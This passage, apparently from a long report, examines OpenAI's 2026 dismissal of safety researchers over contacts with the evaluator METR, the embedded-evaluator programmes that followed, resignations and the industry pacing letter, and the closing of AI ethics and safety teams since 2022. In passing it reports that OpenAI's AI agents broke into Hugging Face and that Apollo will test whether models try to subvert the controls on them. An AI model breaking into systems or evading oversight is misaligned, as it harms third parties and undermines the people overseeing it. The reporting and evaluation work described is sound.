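Silence about the reasons for a dismissal may also frighten the staff who remain. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, but it may not protect an employee who is simply answering an evaluator's technical questions as part of the job. Wang warned that staff could now expect to lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outside groups, without ever learning why. This is a prediction from someone with a grievance, but she and her co-authors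 were until recently colleagues of the people they describe as afraid.

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 and published an essay, gives a separate account of its culture and had no dismissal of his own to contest. But even an accurate account of that culture cannot establish why OpenAI fired three particular people.

### What an evaluator needs and what a company may withhold

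According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators looking for the root cause of such an incident should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. They should also have complete transcripts and be able to interview staff and search training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also run experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR had only some of this at OpenAI.

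Companies have good reasons to hold back some of this information. Competitors would gain from knowing how a model was built, and the records of a break-in may reveal weaknesses that another attacker could use. But a company's most valuable secrets can also be an evaluator's most useful evidence. Blumenthal, for example, asked OpenAI how particular technical changes to Astra would affect oversight of its reasoning. Answering fully would require describing part of the design. Korbak and Balesni both specialised in this subject, so even a careful conversation with an outsider could come close to revealing a trade secret.

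A company can manage the risk by showing evaluators a great deal and reviewing what they publish. METR worked this way with four companies in early 2026. It received non-public information, wrote each company a private report, and published only what that company approved. An employee who tells the evaluator too much under this arrangement has not disclosed it to the public. The alternative is to control the conversations themselves, so staff must know what they can say in each one.

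OpenAI's summer investigation seems to have involved both kinds of control. The company could redact METR's report, but Korbak, as the technical contact, presumably also had to decide many times a day what to explain. The company may fire an employee in that position for saying too much, while nobody outside is likely to notice if he says too little. When the rules are unclear, a cautious employee therefore tends to stay quiet, and the evaluation gets worse even though no manager has ordered anyone to obstruct it.

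A company can't reasonably leave the decision to disclose information to each employee's conscience. It owns the information, and a researcher who sincerely believes that safety requires a disclosure may be wrong about the danger or careless with the secret. But a company that writes its disclosure rules while investigating its own failure has an obvious interest in making them narrow. At a minimum, it should put a rule in writing before it punishes anyone for breaking it.

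OpenAI and the researchers disagree about whether it did. Both could be right if a general confidentiality policy was already in force while instructions for the investigation were still being developed. The dispute would then depend on whether OpenAI, by assigning Korbak to work with METR, had permitted him to discuss what METR asked about. The terms of METR's access and the text of his messages would probably settle that, regardless of any legal protection for such contacts.

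### What became of Altman's pledge

On 12 September, shortly after Anthropic made a similar pledge, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 22 September the company published principles for the work, summarised in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Assessors would examine OpenAI's safety cases, ask whether its training methods reward deception, and test whether its safeguards withstand attack. OpenAI wanted them to "reach their own conclusions", but developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions. The dismissals became public on 1 October.

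Anthropic was quicker to give evaluators access. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had desks, company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic kept the power to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for conversations with employees, publication, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Such rules are clearly useful in a field where people move freely between evaluators and companies, as Balesni did.

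The four assignments differ a good deal. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and can set its own priorities there. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked much like contract work.

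Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, published the terms of its six-week pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The pilot was due to start in early December. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment and controls its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company. The Safety and Security Committee will get the full report.

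Apollo's terms cover the kind of contact that got Korbak into trouble. As Mowshowitz quotes them, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. These terms and the list of pre-approved employees partly meet the researchers' third recommendation by shifting decisions from the individual researcher toward the company, which leaves staff who follow the terms with less to guess about.

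Few people outside OpenAI regard the programme as what Altman promised. Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR reported that Korbak called the September pledge "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for its choice of assessors and for acting without being forced to, but concluded that the pledge remained unmet. He noticed that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises that AI companies made in September, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

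Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, countered that OpenAI was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. By early December 2026, OpenAI had given outside assessors real access, but with limits that ordinary employees don't face. The researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their firing to end its work with METR had not come true.

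### Two earlier contested dismissals

OpenAI had fired a safety researcher over contact with outsiders once before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, of the Superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information. In a podcast interview that June, he said the supposed leak was a document of his own ideas about preparing for advanced AI, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed sensitive material first and that such sharing was normal at OpenAI. He had also sent board members a memo criticising the company's security, and said OpenAI told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than just warning him.

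In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz took Aschenbrenner's side. The leaking charge emerged after a team had gone through all of Aschenbrenner's communications, so Mowshowitz assumed it was the worst the team could find. He reasoned that if Aschenbrenner's account was true and complete, the charge was "at best a pretext". OpenAI had also faulted Aschenbrenner for discussing with a think tank and a friend his view that governments would probably take over the most advanced AI projects.

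The conclusion depends heavily on that "if". A search that turns up one modest breach is to be expected from managers looking for an excuse, but also from managers who take every breach seriously. Mowshowitz had seen no denial from the company when he wrote, but the following month OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure.

OpenAI fired safety executive Ryan Beiermeister in January 2026 over an accusation of sex discrimination, which she denies. Her case involved no outsiders. According to The Wall Street Journal, she had opposed ChatGPT's planned adult mode, partly because she doubted that the company could keep the content away from teenagers. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised, and it has now made much the same denial in all three cases. A company that had punished an objection would probably deny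 it too, so the denials do little to show which explanation is correct.

### The cases against the four explanations

| Explanation | Korbak, Wang and Balesni (2026) | Aschenbrenner (2024) | Beiermeister (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression of a costly objection | Korbak and Balesni worked on a weakness of OpenAI's newest model, and OpenAI has kept its reasons vague. But METR's report was already public, and OpenAI later signed a new agreement with METR. | He had criticised the company's security to the board, and says OpenAI told him this made the difference. OpenAI denies it. | She opposed a product before its launch. OpenAI denies any connection. |
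| Protection of confidential information | This is OpenAI's stated reason. The researchers acknowledge outside contacts and an opened email, but say they acted in good faith. | This is OpenAI's stated reason. He acknowledges sharing a document but says it contained nothing sensitive. | OpenAI does not claim this. |
| Cost-cutting or duplication | OpenAI does not claim this. | OpenAI does not claim this. | OpenAI does not claim this. |
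| Personal conduct | OpenAI alleges a "pattern of misconduct", apparently all of it about handling information. | OpenAI also disliked how he discussed policy with outsiders. | This is OpenAI's stated reason. She denies it, and no evidence is public. |

Aschenbrenner's case is the closest match for the October firings. In both cases, OpenAI cited confidentiality and the employee answered that sharing work with outside safety researchers was normal there. That answer would be more convincing if colleagues who shared similar material had kept their jobs. Mowshowitz relays a claim that several dozen former colleagues had confirmed what the norms were when Aschenbrenner worked there. No comparable count exists for 2026, and OpenAI may have tightened its rules since then, perhaps because it had more valuable secrets to protect.

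For Korbak and Balesni, the most likely explanation combines the first two rows of the table. The researchers' own account makes it hard to believe that OpenAI invented the confidentiality issue. It is unknown whether OpenAI would have fired a less troublesome employee for the same messages. A wish to silence critics does not fully explain the dismissals, because 394 employees signed a petition that used Wang's term "pacing", and the three researchers do not accuse OpenAI of punishing anyone for signing it.

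Wang's case fits least well. If she opened one email by accident and reported it within minutes, firing her seems wildly disproportionate, which raises the suspicion that OpenAI had another reason. The company has not publicly said that it has evidence she did more. She was fired alongside two men accused of different things, which could mean that one investigation uncovered several breaches or that managers had already decided to fire all three.

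OpenAI could test these possibilities without publishing any secrets. The Safety and Security Committee, to which the researchers addressed their letter, could compare how the company treated them with how it treated other employees who opened emails they shouldn't have or told an evaluator too much.

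## Resignations and protests that employers tolerated or endorsed

About three weeks before OpenAI's dismissals became public, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of risking everyone's lives. Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him under their own names, and within a week their chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he mostly agreed too. This case and a few others from 2026 suggest that AI companies sometimes tolerate dissent.

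### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Coxon announced on X that he was leaving the industry after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He had worked not on safety but on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people and builds its own successors.

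Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped, and he did not think private companies should make that decision alone. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes more of Coxon's thread, where he wrote that executives "express fear privately" but choose sensible-sounding words for the press, and that a remedy might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

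Coxon said he had been at Anthropic for four months. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that employees must stay for six before any shares vest, so he left with none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Losing the shares was the ordinary result of leaving early, not a penalty Anthropic imposed. He still held equity in OpenAI, but that hardly explains his posts, since they attacked OpenAI too.

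He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He was criticising a strategy and where it might lead, which is easier for an employer to accept than an accusation about a particular product or manager.

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, or getting AI systems to act as their developers intend. He replied on X that Coxon was correct, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that human extinction "could happen in the next few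 years". The company's official statement, by contrast, cited "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", paddo reports.

Hubinger's percentage is a personal guess. His remark about the missing plan is more informative, because he was describing his own area of responsibility at a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

Four days after the resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay arguing that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. paddo argues that they agreed only about the danger. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting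 model training or technical progress".

### What Anthropic did next

In the same essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. METR's team had begun work by mid-October. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

On 30 November Amodei announced two further steps, which Lotz (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (the files a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment. The company would also try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial",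 because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

If he is right about the size of competitors' leads, Anthropic gave something up by delaying, which writing an essay does not require. But the public has only his word for it, and no earlier schedule to compare it with. The 14-day wait is shorter and explicitly experimental.

Anthropic kept building more powerful models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe AI is possible. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also defended what he calls the Race to the Top, in which a commercially successful company adopts good safety practices and competitors copy them to attract staff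 and customers. Coxon had resigned over much the same reasoning. He thought Anthropic understood the stakes but had convinced itself that it must build advanced AI first because nobody else would act responsibly.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company racing to set the standard for safety also spurs its competitors to race toward superintelligence. He considers Anthropic's standard "still woefully inadequate" and doubts that it is worth spurring on competitors. Amodei concedes that a company can also set an example from second place, though less powerfully. This weakens the case for staying at the front, but Amodei can reply that a company will lose its influence if it falls far enough behind.

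It is unclear how much of this Coxon caused. His resignation may have hastened the September essay, but Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had already supported a pause in June, three months before he resigned, on the condition that "multiple well-resourced labs" in several countries agreed to stop too.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In late July, employees at several AI companies jointly warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that development could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing such development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counts 1,224 signers.

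According to an early tally he quotes, 546 of the signers worked at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, including DeepMind. Based on LinkedIn staff numbers, they made up 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of those companies' workforces, respectively. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies.

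Some signers added blunter public statements. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race". His colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development, which would halt OpenAI's main business.

The letter was much easier for a company to support than the 2018 Project Maven letter, in which employees demanded that Google give up a contract. The pacing signers asked nothing of their employers, and any limits resulting from their request would also bind competitors. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused them of "softpedaling". He argued that if engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. Mowshowitz shared some of his frustration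 but thought the mild wording was necessary to get so many signatures.

A petition signed by the chief executive is barely a protest. OpenAI's endorsement in July did not make it lenient in other disputes with safety staff, as the firings that autumn showed.

### Two departures in February

Earlier in the year, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within days of each other, according to *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026). They received no such endorsement. In a note about leaving, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote of having "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", a general remark not tied to any particular decision.

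Zoë Hitzig, who worked on ethics and policy questions at OpenAI, wrote in The New York Times that she had left because the company was testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued that users had confided their worries about health, relationships and money to it, creating "an archive of human candour that has no precedent". OpenAI had promised to label advertisements clearly and to keep private conversations from advertisers. City AM's *Should we be worried that AI's referees are leaving the pitch?*, published a couple of weeks after she quit, still listed advertising among the revenue sources OpenAI was exploring.

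paddo describes silence as the companies' usual response to earlier resignations. Sharma's announcement reached about one million views on X, against 169 million for Coxon's within five days. paddo attributes the difference to the serving employees who confirmed what Coxon had written. It could partly run the other way, since colleagues have more reason to comment on a post that everyone is already reading.

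### Attacks from politicians and commentators

Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, responded to Coxon by calling for action on AI, but others were hostile to the warnings. On 5 October the Republican senator Bernie Moreno sent Amodei a letter accusing him of an "alarmist approach" (Stan 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). Moreno cited Coxon, Hubinger, and Amodei's own estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". He said he did not understand how Anthropic could ask Americans to invest their savings while warning them that its product might lead to their extinction. He also complained that such warnings left out how the technology could defend people against the same threats.

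Moreno's question about investors is fair, but concern for investors is at least as much a reason for disclosure as for silence. A company that privately feared a catastrophe and sold shares without mentioning it would treat investors worse than one that disclosed its fear.

Some Republicans doubted the prediction, and so did the senior Democrat on one congressional committee, who told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Neither Coxon nor Hubinger offered a calculation that would answer these doubts. They know current systems from their work, but a forecast of extinction also depends on how future systems will behave and how governments will react, and training models gives a researcher no special insight into how governments will react.

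Other critics questioned Coxon himself. Two days after he resigned, the conservative site Townhall published Bolt (2026), *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, and said in the headline that the story had become "a Lot More Complicated". paddo lists several objections then in circulation. Some critics said Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only six weeks. Sceptics also noticed that The Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his first post, and that three AI policy accounts had shared the thread within 15 minutes.

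That timing is good evidence that Coxon planned the publicity and had help, but it has little bearing on whether he was right. Hubinger and Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, supported the substance of what he said. In paddo's judgement, there is less evidence for the claims that money from safety-advocacy fellowships was behind the resignation, although nobody had answered them.

The most serious charge is that the warnings serve the companies. AI companies have publicised the dangers of their own technology, and sceptics see this as a way to make the products seem all-powerful, as the Associated Press noted in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic appealed for a slowdown in June, days after it had reportedly filed for a stock market listing at a valuation approaching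 $1 trillion. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said of the appeal, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a version of the argument that does not depend on anyone's sincerity. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But he does not think the industry should police itself, and Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A limit that holds every company to the same pace tends to preserve the leader's advantage. Amodei himself said a merit of coordinated pacing was that developers would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

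This is a strong reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it doesn't explain Coxon's behaviour well, because he gave up his chance of Anthropic shares and suggested a ban that would have hurt every company in the race. Moreno thought the warnings would cause panic, whereas the sceptics think they advertise the product. The warnings could do both, with different audiences, but critics can't just combine the two complaints.

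### What tolerance proves

An employer can agree with a critic in words, change a decision, or merely refrain from punishment. These responses do not always go together.

| Case | Agreement in words | Change in decisions | Freedom from punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Amodei mostly agreed | Outside evaluators, a six-week delay and a 14-day wait, but no pause | He lost only shares that had not vested |
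| Hubinger and Marks | Amodei accepted much the same diagnosis | The same steps | Hubinger was still at Anthropic in early October |
| Pacing letter | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it | The signers asked for none from their employers | No known reprisal for signing |
| Sharma | None known | None known | No known reprisal |
| Hitzig | None known | OpenAI was still exploring advertising weeks later | No known reprisal |

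An employer's stated agreement with a protest is the weakest evidence that it tolerates dissent. Anthropic's leaders had described AI as dangerous since they founded the company, so Coxon's warning matched part of their public position. Hitzig, the only person in the table who objected to a specific source of revenue, is not known to have won any agreement from her employer.

Freedom from punishment means more for people who stay than for people who leave, because a company has few ways to punish someone who has already resigned, though it can still sue or try to silence them. Coxon was evidently not silenced, since four weeks after quitting he was due to testify at a New York City Council hearing alongside Logan Graham, who runs Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).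 The council had warned that it might issue subpoenas, so Anthropic's attendance is not a sign of goodwill.

Hubinger's case is the better test, because he kept his job after saying publicly that his employer had no plan for the central problem in his field. This is hard to reconcile with a policy of punishing all criticism. But he is senior, he praised the company's efforts in the same post, and Amodei expressed a similar view within days. A junior employee who criticised one launch without any executive's support would face a different risk.

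Changing a decision is the response to criticism that is hardest for a company to fake, but also the hardest to trace to a particular critic. Anthropic's delay came after the resignation, but also after the Hugging Face incident and a similar, less severe incident of its own. Even so, someone who cares mainly about public safety should value a changed decision more than any number of sympathetic posts.

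In all these cases except Hitzig's, the critics objected to the direction of the whole industry, and the companies could agree without giving up a product. Gebru and Mitchell's team, by contrast, had sometimes cost Google revenue. The cases are therefore limited evidence that employers tolerate dissent. A tougher test would involve employees who want their company to hold back a particular model.

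## Teams closed, cut or moved between 2022 and 2026

A company can close an ethics or safety team it no longer wants without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. In most of the closures reported since 2022, the company transferred the staff, so there was no firing to contest, and the dispute is over whether the work continued after the transfer.

*Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) collected the cuts at Meta, Twitter and Twitch. The Microsoft figures come from Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, and most of the OpenAI dates come from TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. A dash in the table means the reports give no figure or reason.

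| Date | Team | Size before | Size after | Company's reason | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Meta, Responsible AI | – | – | Closer integration with product design | Product design groups |
| September 2022 | Meta, Responsible Innovation | About 24 | 0 | Staff should work directly with product teams | Product teams, along with most of the members |
| About November 2022 | Twitter, machine-learning ethics | – | 0 | – | – |
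| October 2022 to March 2023 | Microsoft, Ethics and Society | About 30 at its 2020 peak, about 7 after October 2022 | 0 | Speed, then a shift of effort to product teams | Product teams and other responsible AI groups |
| March 2023 | Twitch (Amazon), responsible AI | – | – | – | – |
| May 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment | About 25 | 0 | Merger into wider research | Other research teams |
| October 2024 | OpenAI, AGI Readiness | – | 0 | – | – (its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned) |
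| February 2026 | OpenAI, Mission Alignment | 7 | 0 | – | Other teams |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, Preparedness (OpenAI denies closing it) | – | – | Streamlining | Senior staff in existing teams, divided by subject |

Accounts of some cuts conflict. According to Bove, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had laid off Twitch's whole ethical AI unit, but Duffy wrote only that Twitch had laid off "some employees" who worked on responsible AI and other safety matters. The Financial Times also listed Google among the companies making cuts, which Google called "inaccurate".

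Twitter's cut looks the most deliberate of the early ones. Members of the team knew Elon Musk meant to eliminate it once he bought the company, and hurried to publish months of research before he arrived. According to Bove, Twitter cut the team days before the first general layoffs rather than as part of them. Katie Paul of the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, told Duffy that Twitter's move "provided cover" for other companies. That may be true of the cuts in 2023, but Meta had closed its Responsible Innovation team before Musk took over Twitter.

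### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had roughly 30 engineers, designers and philosophers at its largest, in 2020. It invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which product designers imagined the harm an AI system might do. By 2022 it was studying the risks of putting OpenAI's technology into Microsoft's products. A reorganisation in October 2022 left it with about seven people.

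Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting where John Montgomery, Microsoft's corporate vice president for AI, explained the change. He told the team that the pressure from the company's chief executive and chief technology officer to get OpenAI's newest models to customers fast was "very very high", and that much of the team would move elsewhere because of it. An employee asked him to reconsider, citing the "negative impacts" the company had already had on society. He declined, saying "the pressures remain the same". When asked whether the team was finished, he said it was "evolving" and that more of the work would now happen inside product teams. On 6 March 2023 he closed the team in a video call with its remaining members.

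Microsoft had a financial reason to hurry. It had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

Microsoft was also laying off 10,000 people at the time, roughly 5% of its workforce according to Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team*. The obvious way to check whether ethics staff were targeted is to compare the share of ethics jobs lost with the share of all jobs lost, but at Microsoft the result depends on which jobs are counted.

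| Loss measured | Share lost | Against 5% across the company |
|---|---|---|
| Positions on the team in March 2023 | 7 of 7, or 100% | 20 times as high |
| Jobs lost, out of the team at its 2020 peak | At most 7 of about 30, or 23% | Up to 5 times as high |
| Jobs lost, out of all responsible AI staff | At most 7 of 200 or more, or 3.5% | Lower |

The last row relies on Microsoft's statement that "hundreds" of people still worked on responsible AI, which means at least 200. It is the best row for judging the whole function, but also the least reliable. Microsoft told Platformer that over six years its product teams and its Office of Responsible AI had gained staff accountable for its AI principles, but also that everyone at the company shares that duty. The "hundreds" could therefore include product managers with one extra duty as well as full-time ethicists. Microsoft also gave no earlier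 total, so outsiders cannot compare the growth it claimed with the 30 positions it removed.

Even the 100% in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because managers often cut whole teams rather than individuals. If a company cuts 5% of its staff by closing small teams, about one small team in 20 will close even if nobody singled it out.

The January layoffs may have ended the team, but they don't explain why it was already so small. It had shrunk to about seven people in October, three months earlier, and Montgomery gave speed as the reason.

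### When the company-wide average misleads

Comparing layoffs on one team with those across the whole company can also suggest targeting where there was none. In early 2023 Mark Zuckerberg said Meta wanted "a more optimal ratio of engineers to other roles". Under that policy, an ethics researcher who doesn't write code is more likely to be laid off than an engineer, whatever managers think of ethics. It is fairer to compare ethics teams with other staff who neither build nor sell the product, such as those in public relations. Twitter cut much of its public relations department too. None of the reports breaks the layoffs down this way.

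Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team but probably cut only a small share of the team's jobs, so a count of closed teams would overstate the job losses. The company told Bove that most of the team's two dozen members were still at Meta, working with product teams.

OpenAI was expanding and moved its staff rather than laying them off, so the test does not work there. The nearest equivalent is to see who else left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the summer's departures, including the head of ethics, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. But the company also lost its chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer, and Altman's deputy, who had taken leave for health reasons. One source called the exits an overdue clearing-out of leaders who had underperformed. The list is poor evidence that OpenAI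 was targeting safety in particular, because it includes so many commercial executives.

### The promise of 20% of computing power

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, it wrote that it had no way to steer a system much smarter than people or to stop one from "going rogue". It said it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. "Compute" means time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Less than a year later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to that amount, citing half a dozen people who knew its work.

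The phrase "secured to date" based the promise on the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. OpenAI also did not specify a schedule. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and nearly everything in the fourth.

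According to Tech Brew, an investigation that The New Yorker published in April 2026 put the team's actual share at around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. If that share is measured on the same basis as the promise, the team got at most a tenth of what the most generous reading required and less than half of what it should have had at 5% a year, but was on schedule under the last reading.

OpenAI could therefore argue that it had not yet broken its promise when it dissolved the team after ten months. It did not answer Kahn's questions, so we don't know whether it would make this argument. The argument would also require the commitment to continue after the team was dissolved, and nothing in Kahn's account suggests that the researchers were given the computing power in their new posts.

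According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI reviewed computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team still published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said that the lack of chips delayed its more ambitious ideas.

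Most of the sources said that the team's access to chips got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then had to take him back. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, had voted for the firing. He never returned to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the team had been short of chips from its first days. These accounts can both be right if the shortage began early and then worsened, but in that case it cannot have begun as punishment for the board fight.

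Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever's exit became public. He wrote on X that for months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute", and that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024) reports that he ended by urging the remaining staff to change the culture themselves, telling them "I am counting on you." He complained about priorities and resources, and did not claim that anyone had punished him for objecting. His posts and Kahn's sources suggest that OpenAI neglected his team. Five of those sources backed his account, but they spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their vested equity.

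Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep up with "the stakes of each new model". They described relying much more on testing the models OpenAI was building than on theories about how to control later ones. They were defending the company, but they also disagreed with Leike about research, because Superalignment existed to work on systems that nobody had built yet.

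After Leike left, OpenAI told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was reassigning them. By August 2024, Fortune had identified eight more researchers who had left the company, including co-founder John Schulman.

### The case for moving the work into product groups

Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have all defended their reorganisations in much the same way. They argue that a small central team cannot examine everything a large company makes. If 10,000 people were 5% of Microsoft's workforce, the company had about 200,000 employees, or nearly 7,000 for each member of the Ethics and Society team at the team's peak. The companies also argue that specialists who sit with the engineers hear about a feature while it is still easy to change. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, made this case in July 2026, when the company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president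 of research and safety. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reports that he wanted safety staff involved "earlier" in decisions about models, products and launches.

TNW adds that colleagues can send warnings to a central team and then forget them, and that many security departments have moved their specialists into engineering teams for this reason. When OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, Holmes wrote in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that there might be merit in no longer keeping the researchers separate, but that critics had good reason to be sceptical.

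According to TNW's summary, critics mainly object that safety staff who report to the head of research are less independent, and have less power to delay a product, than staff who report separately. A specialist on one product may also miss a danger that arises from several products together.

Former Microsoft staff dispute that the central team was remote from products. One told Platformer that colleagues would read the principles issued by the Office of Responsible AI and say, "I don't know how this applies." The team also wrote rules where none existed. If that is accurate, Microsoft gave the work to the people who had needed the team's help with it. The seven team members who stayed on after October said they were too few to carry out their plans.

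But the same staff describe an episode that weakens the case for central teams. In 2022 they tested Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and found that an artist's name and a medium were enough to produce images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own work. In a memo, they warned of damage to artists and to Microsoft's brand, and proposed blocking the names of living artists and building a marketplace for their work. Employees say the company did neither before it launched the tool in several countries. Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both statements could be true if the company chose milder changes. Either way, the central team did not get its own remedies adopted, so dispersing such a team may remove less protection than its defenders suppose.

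Hardly any testimony covers what the transferred employees did next, which matters most. The careers of two OpenAI team leaders give a hint. Joshua Achiam ran Mission Alignment, which Platformer describes as promoting the company's goal that artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as a person) should benefit everyone. He became "chief futurist" when the team closed in February 2026 and had left OpenAI by August. Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness and moved after about five months to studying AI that improves itself. Neither move shows that anyone abandoned the work, but frequent changes of leadership make it hard to build expertise.

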